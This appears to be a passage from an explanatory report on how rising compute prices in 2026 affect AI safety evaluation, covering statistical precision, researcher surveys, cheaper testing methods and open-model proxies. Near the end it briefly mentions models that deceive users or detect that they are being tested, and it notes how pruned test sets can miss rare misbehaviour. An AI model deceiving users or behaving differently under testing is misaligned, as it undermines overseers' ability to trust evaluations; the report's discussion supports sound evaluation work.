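Making staff more productive changes the cheapest mix of staff and compute in the same way as lowering staff costs. If agents doubled what each of the example team's researchers could do, and prices stayed at their base-date level, compute for experiments should rise from 30% of spending to 46% with a σ near 0, because the team would otherwise have more ideas than it could test. With a σ of 2, it should fall to about 18%.

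In this calculation, the team should count its agents' tokens as labour and only the GPU-hours for experiments as compute. Otherwise, replacing a researcher's work with an agent's would look like a shift towards experiments, even if the team ran the same number as before.

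## What happens to research output when compute costs more?

Researchers have yet to measure how the rise in GPU rents in 2026 affected AI safety research. Part of the effect follows from basic statistics, because a team with a fixed budget for test runs can afford fewer of them and gets less precise results. The rest depends on how the team adapts, and most evidence on that comes from AI research in general.

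### What counts as output

Papers are the easiest output to count, but a team that loses compute may publish just as many with a smaller experiment in each, so the count may not show the loss. Citations give some idea of a paper's influence, though they also depend on how well known its authors are.

Completed evaluations are a more natural measure for a testing team. If the $10 million team still had $3 million for compute after the price rise, it would complete 12 evaluations a year instead of 17, at 100,000 GPU-hours each. It could still complete 17 by running each test fewer times, but then this count wouldn't show the loss either.

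The missing runs would make the results less precise, meaning they would vary more if the team repeated the test. Precision is easy to calculate, but a precise answer to an unimportant question is worth little. Funders ultimately want solved problems, such as a training method that reliably stops models from deceiving their users. Solving a problem can take years, and experts often disagree about whether it is really solved, so counting solved problems can't show the effect of one year's prices.

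### Fewer runs and less precise results

If a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of runs, a team that does $n$ runs can estimate that fraction with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{\text{money for runs}}{\text{price of a run}}$$

If the price of a run rises by 38%, as SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year H100 contracts, the same money buys 28% fewer runs. The standard error grows by only 18%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

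For example, a team that could once afford 1,000 runs can now afford 723. If the model misbehaves in 20% of them, the 95% margin of error widens from 2.5 percentage points to 2.9. If the team is comparing two versions of a model, the smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting rises from about 5 points with 1,000 runs of each version to nearly 6 with 723.

The price rise does more harm to research on rare failures. A team needs 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. After the price rise it can afford only 2,167, which more than doubles its chance of missing the failure, from 5% to 11%. If the team sees no failures in 2,995 runs, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but 2,167 runs without a failure only support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 723.

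The loss is larger if the team also has to cover higher salaries. The example team lost 34% of its GPU-hours when it kept every post and staff costs rose by 4%. With 34% fewer runs, its standard error would rise by 23% and its chance of missing the rare failure would reach 14%. By contrast, a team that pays by the token could cut its standard error by 37% if tokens became 60% cheaper, its tests stayed the same length and it spent the savings on extra runs.

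A team can limit the damage by choosing carefully which runs to drop. Most evaluations use a set of tasks with several attempts at each. For $m$ tasks and $k$ attempts per task,

$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{\text{variance between tasks}}{m} + \frac{\text{variance within tasks}}{m \times k}$$

Suppose a team runs 100 tasks with five attempts at each, and the variance is 0.09 between tasks and 0.16 between attempts at the same task. These variances are invented, but tasks usually differ a lot in difficulty. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If the team drops 28 tasks, it rises to 4.1. If the team cuts the same number of runs by making only three or four attempts at each task, it rises only to 3.7. Cutting attempts instead of tasks does little to preserve the chance of catching a rare failure, which depends mainly on the total number of runs.

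### What researchers say limits them

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what held back their work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. CSET built a pool of about 31,000 people who had published at leading AI venues or worked in industry. Of these, 410 completed the survey and another 123 completed part of it.

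Among respondents, 90% said talent was very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Asked what they would do first if their budget doubled, about half said they would hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would buy compute.

Compute shortages seem to have changed projects more often than they stopped them. In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. If safety researchers behave the same way, higher prices would first lead to smaller studies rather than fewer, and this change would not show up in a count of papers.

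The averages may not apply to a team that uses a lot of compute. According to CSET, heavier users worried more about access and were more likely to make compute their first budget priority. The example team spends 30% of its budget on compute, so it may well be closer to these users than to the typical respondent. Respondents also answered before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer researchers worked with large language models.

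Prolific's *what ai practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in ai development* has more direct evidence on safety. Asked for their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work, 30% of practitioners chose the limits of human feedback, 24% evaluation, 22% gaps in theory, and 15% compute and other resources. Prolific sells human feedback, so it benefits from that ranking. Still, 15% is not negligible, and a shortage of compute may also make evaluation harder.

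*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of academics about compute. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting two or three days for a GPU. Most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. Only 50 people replied, recruited through social media, Slack and word of mouth, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. But the answers suggest a loss that measures of research output can't capture, which is the experiments researchers never propose because they lack the compute.

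### Does more compute lead to better research?

Companies had moved far ahead of universities in building AI models well before the 2026 price rise. Their models were already 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021, according to research cited in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Allen and Taufer report that by 2024 industry produced nearly 90% of notable models, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

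Universities also differ widely. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of US computing departments in which annual research spending at the 90th percentile recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while spending at the 25th percentile stayed nearly flat. Higher compute prices would probably hurt departments near the 25th percentile more, since their budgets aren't growing.

These gaps don't show how much compute itself contributes, because researchers have shifted to industry too. About 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. If companies produce better research, the reason could be their compute, their staff or both.

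Two studies have compared individual papers instead. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that others can adapt for many purposes) from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Papers whose authors had more GPUs tended to be accepted and cited more often. Citations were modestly linked to the number of GPUs and more strongly linked to total computing power. Hao and colleagues caution that reputation, professional networks and other institutional resources probably explain some of the link.

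*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. It measures each paper's computing power by the largest set of GPUs that its authors reported. The citation analysis compares 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 with others on the same topic from the same year. Ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations. The 20% of papers with the most computing power had at least 84% of all the computing power but at most 32% of the citations.

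On that estimate, a 28% cut in computing power would lower a paper's citation rank by about half a percentile point, which is too small to notice. But a funder can't use the estimate to predict the effect of a price rise. A team might keep the same GPUs and use them for fewer hours, which would not change Chen and colleagues' measure. The measure also leaves out models that researchers use through a provider's service.

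Better-known authors account for some of the link. In a slightly smaller sample, Chen and colleagues estimated an effect of 3.1 points, which fell to 2.7 when they adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, their experience and their institutions' visibility. They couldn't adjust for how promising each idea was, and a lab may give its best ideas the most GPUs. Those papers might have done well with fewer.

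The data could also understate the relationship, because published GPU counts are noisy and noise tends to make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Hao and colleagues asked first authors how many GPUs they had used, and the answer was higher than the published figure in 46% of the 140 papers they could check.

The way researchers get compute may also influence what they study. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed funding acknowledgements in 104,226 scientific papers. Cloud credits from companies were associated with more use of closed models, which a developer offers only through its own service. Hardware allocations were associated with more use of open-weight models and with more work that modified a model instead of just using it. These associations don't establish causation either, since a researcher who already plans to modify a model will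 look for hardware.

### Evidence from the 2026 price rise

The evidence from 2026 is mostly individual accounts. In November, Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch* reported that a shortage of affordable compute was pushing Indian universities to share GPUs. RV University in Bengaluru was exploring this with its neighbours, and Cochin University of Science and Technology had opened its 24 A100s to outside researchers for a fee. Sharing can keep work going, but the report gives no figures for research the universities delayed or dropped.

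Higher memory prices seem to have directly reduced the scope of some research. The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry* cites a report in the journal Nature of problems at laboratories that already struggled to get computing power. Pravallika Sree Rayanoothala, a plant pathologist in India, told Nature that her team had cut the number of crops in a disease-forecasting project. The team also split its data into smaller pieces to avoid paying for cloud memory. The project could still produce a paper, but it would cover fewer crops.

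In safety testing, it's hard to separate the effect of prices from the effect of access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers' problems with time, access and cost all arise because labs let testers in voluntarily. Testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the labs.

A better study could use the fact that compute contracts expire at different times. A team that renewed its one-year contract in October 2025 could get a much lower price than one that renewed the following March, and the renewal date usually has little to do with how good a team is. Comparing the work of many such teams over the following year would therefore come much closer to measuring the true effect of price. The safety field may be too small for this, but it could work across AI research as a whole. An oversubscribed compute programme could also award some places by lottery and compare winners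 with losers.

### Methods that make studies cheaper

Researchers can recover some of what they lose by running cheaper studies. The table gives measured savings, the first three from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* and the last from Khandelwal and colleagues.

| Method | Measured saving | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions on tests with fixed answers | 100 to 200 times cheaper | Exact scores; the ranking of models barely changes |
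| Fewer tasks on agent tests | 2 to 3.5 times cheaper | The easiest and hardest tasks |
| Grading an agent's code without running it (PaperBench) | About 2 times cheaper | Evidence that the code works |
| More efficient training settings | About 3 times fewer GPU-days for one model | Calendar time, if the team also uses fewer chips |

A team can cancel a 38% price rise by cutting its compute use by a factor of only 1.38, so any one of these savings would be enough. But a team can make each saving only once, so a team that had already trimmed its tests before the price rise would need another method.

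Reduced test sets work because many questions tell a researcher very little about which model is better. Item response theory, which developers of school exams also use, estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In a common version,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates models. Once researchers have estimated $a$ and $b$ from the answers of many earlier models, they can estimate a new model's ability from a few well-chosen questions. One team reduced a 14,000-question knowledge test called MMLU to 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

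A question is most informative about a model that has an even chance of answering it correctly, so the method for agent tests keeps only tasks completed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. The saving is smaller than for fixed questions because each remaining task still takes a long run.

For a safety team, dropping the hardest tasks could defeat the purpose of the test. If no earlier model could carry out a cyberattack, the filter would remove that task, and the team would not notice when a new model succeeded. A prompt that makes one model in 50 misbehave could also be dropped because it seems nearly useless for ranking models, even though it may be the most important prompt in the set. The team could use the filter to compare models and still run the hardest tasks and the most worrying prompts in full.

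Tests that involve training a model can hardly be cut this way. Evaluating a single model design on The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each, and skipping some of them would change what the test measures.

A team can save on the training itself, though. Khandelwal and colleagues tried nearly 3,000 combinations of settings, such as storing less on each chip and recalculating the rest when needed. EleutherAI had trained its Pythia-1B model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With the best settings, four A100s would need 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, compared with 41 days without the optimisations. None of the changes affects the training recipe, so the result should be equally valid. Khandelwal and colleagues projected the 18- and 41-day figures from a few measured training steps rather than training the models to the end.

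The software around a model can matter more than a price rise. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a web-browsing test on which one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded at 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded at 42%. The agents also used different models, so software may not explain the whole difference. A safety team has to find out the most a model can do, so it can't simply pick the cheapest setup and may have to pay to test several before it knows which works best.

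### Batches and repeated text

A provider may charge less for requests that it can answer hours later, when its chips are less busy. This batch processing suits a test with thousands of separate questions, but works badly for agents, which need the result of each step before taking the next. If every step took up to a day, a 100-step task could take more than three months.

A provider may also discount text it has recently processed and cached. Suppose a test asks 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each and sends the same 10,000 tokens of instructions with every question, for a total of 10.5 million input tokens. If cached text costs a tenth of the usual price (a hypothetical discount), the input bill falls by about 86%, though the model's answers still cost the full price. Agents can also benefit, because they resend much of the same history at each step.

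Neither discount should affect the validity of a test, since the model gets the same text. The team should still check that the provider runs the same model version for batched requests. The team should also store only the input, because reusing old answers would make repeated attempts identical and hide the variation the team wants to measure.

### Sharing results and tools

Different groups often pay for the same evaluation. A lab runs it first, then an academic group repeats part of it, and an auditor may do so again. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends that evaluators publish the full record of each run in a common format instead of a single score. The EvalEval Coalition has built such a format and software to convert existing records to it. If two teams split the cost of a $9,500 PaperBench run, each would save $4,750.

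The largest savings come from expensive work that many people can reuse. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods of designing neural networks, is a published table of results from networks that took over 100 years of chip time to train. Other researchers can look up a result that would have taken them from one to more than 100 GPU-hours to produce. An interpretability team could do something similar by publishing the tools it has trained to read a particular model's internal activity. The tools might not work on the next model, so the saving would depend on how many teams study the same model.

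Sharing results also spreads mistakes. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to remove one of its agent setups because test data had leaked into it, and any study that had reused those results would have inherited the error. An independent evaluator that reuses a lab's own records to save money is no longer checking the lab's work. Repeating a random sample of the lab's runs would cost much less than repeating all of them and would probably expose large errors.

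### When can an open model stand in for a frontier one?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the frontier by about four months. Using one can be much cheaper. On the RobotWorld test, for example, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Astra. But the two models also differ in ability, and the cheapest open model may be much more than four months behind the frontier.

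Open models work best for developing general methods. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, methods found on a small open-weight model also worked on somewhat larger ones. That is encouraging, but they may not work on a frontier model hundreds of times larger. A team studying misuse may need to test open models anyway, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

A four-month lag can still matter a lot for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If open models are four months behind in cyber skills too, frontier models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. A test on an open model could then miss an attack that the newest closed model can carry out.

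Two models with the same benchmark scores can differ in how often they deceive users or detect that they are being tested, because their developers trained them differently. Testing an open model therefore can't show whether a particular frontier model is safe to release. Testers also have to examine a lab's safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, on the lab's own system.

A team can still use an open model to get more out of a limited number of frontier runs. It gives a very large set of prompts to the open model and a random sample of them to the frontier model. If the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, the team can use the open model's results to correct for a sample that happened to be unusually easy or hard. When the open model's runs are nearly free, the variance of the estimate becomes

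$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the frontier model's results, $n$ is the number of frontier runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts. A correlation of 0.53 would make up for the 28% of runs that the price rise took away. The method doesn't help with a failure that only the frontier model has, because the open model's results contain no trace of it.
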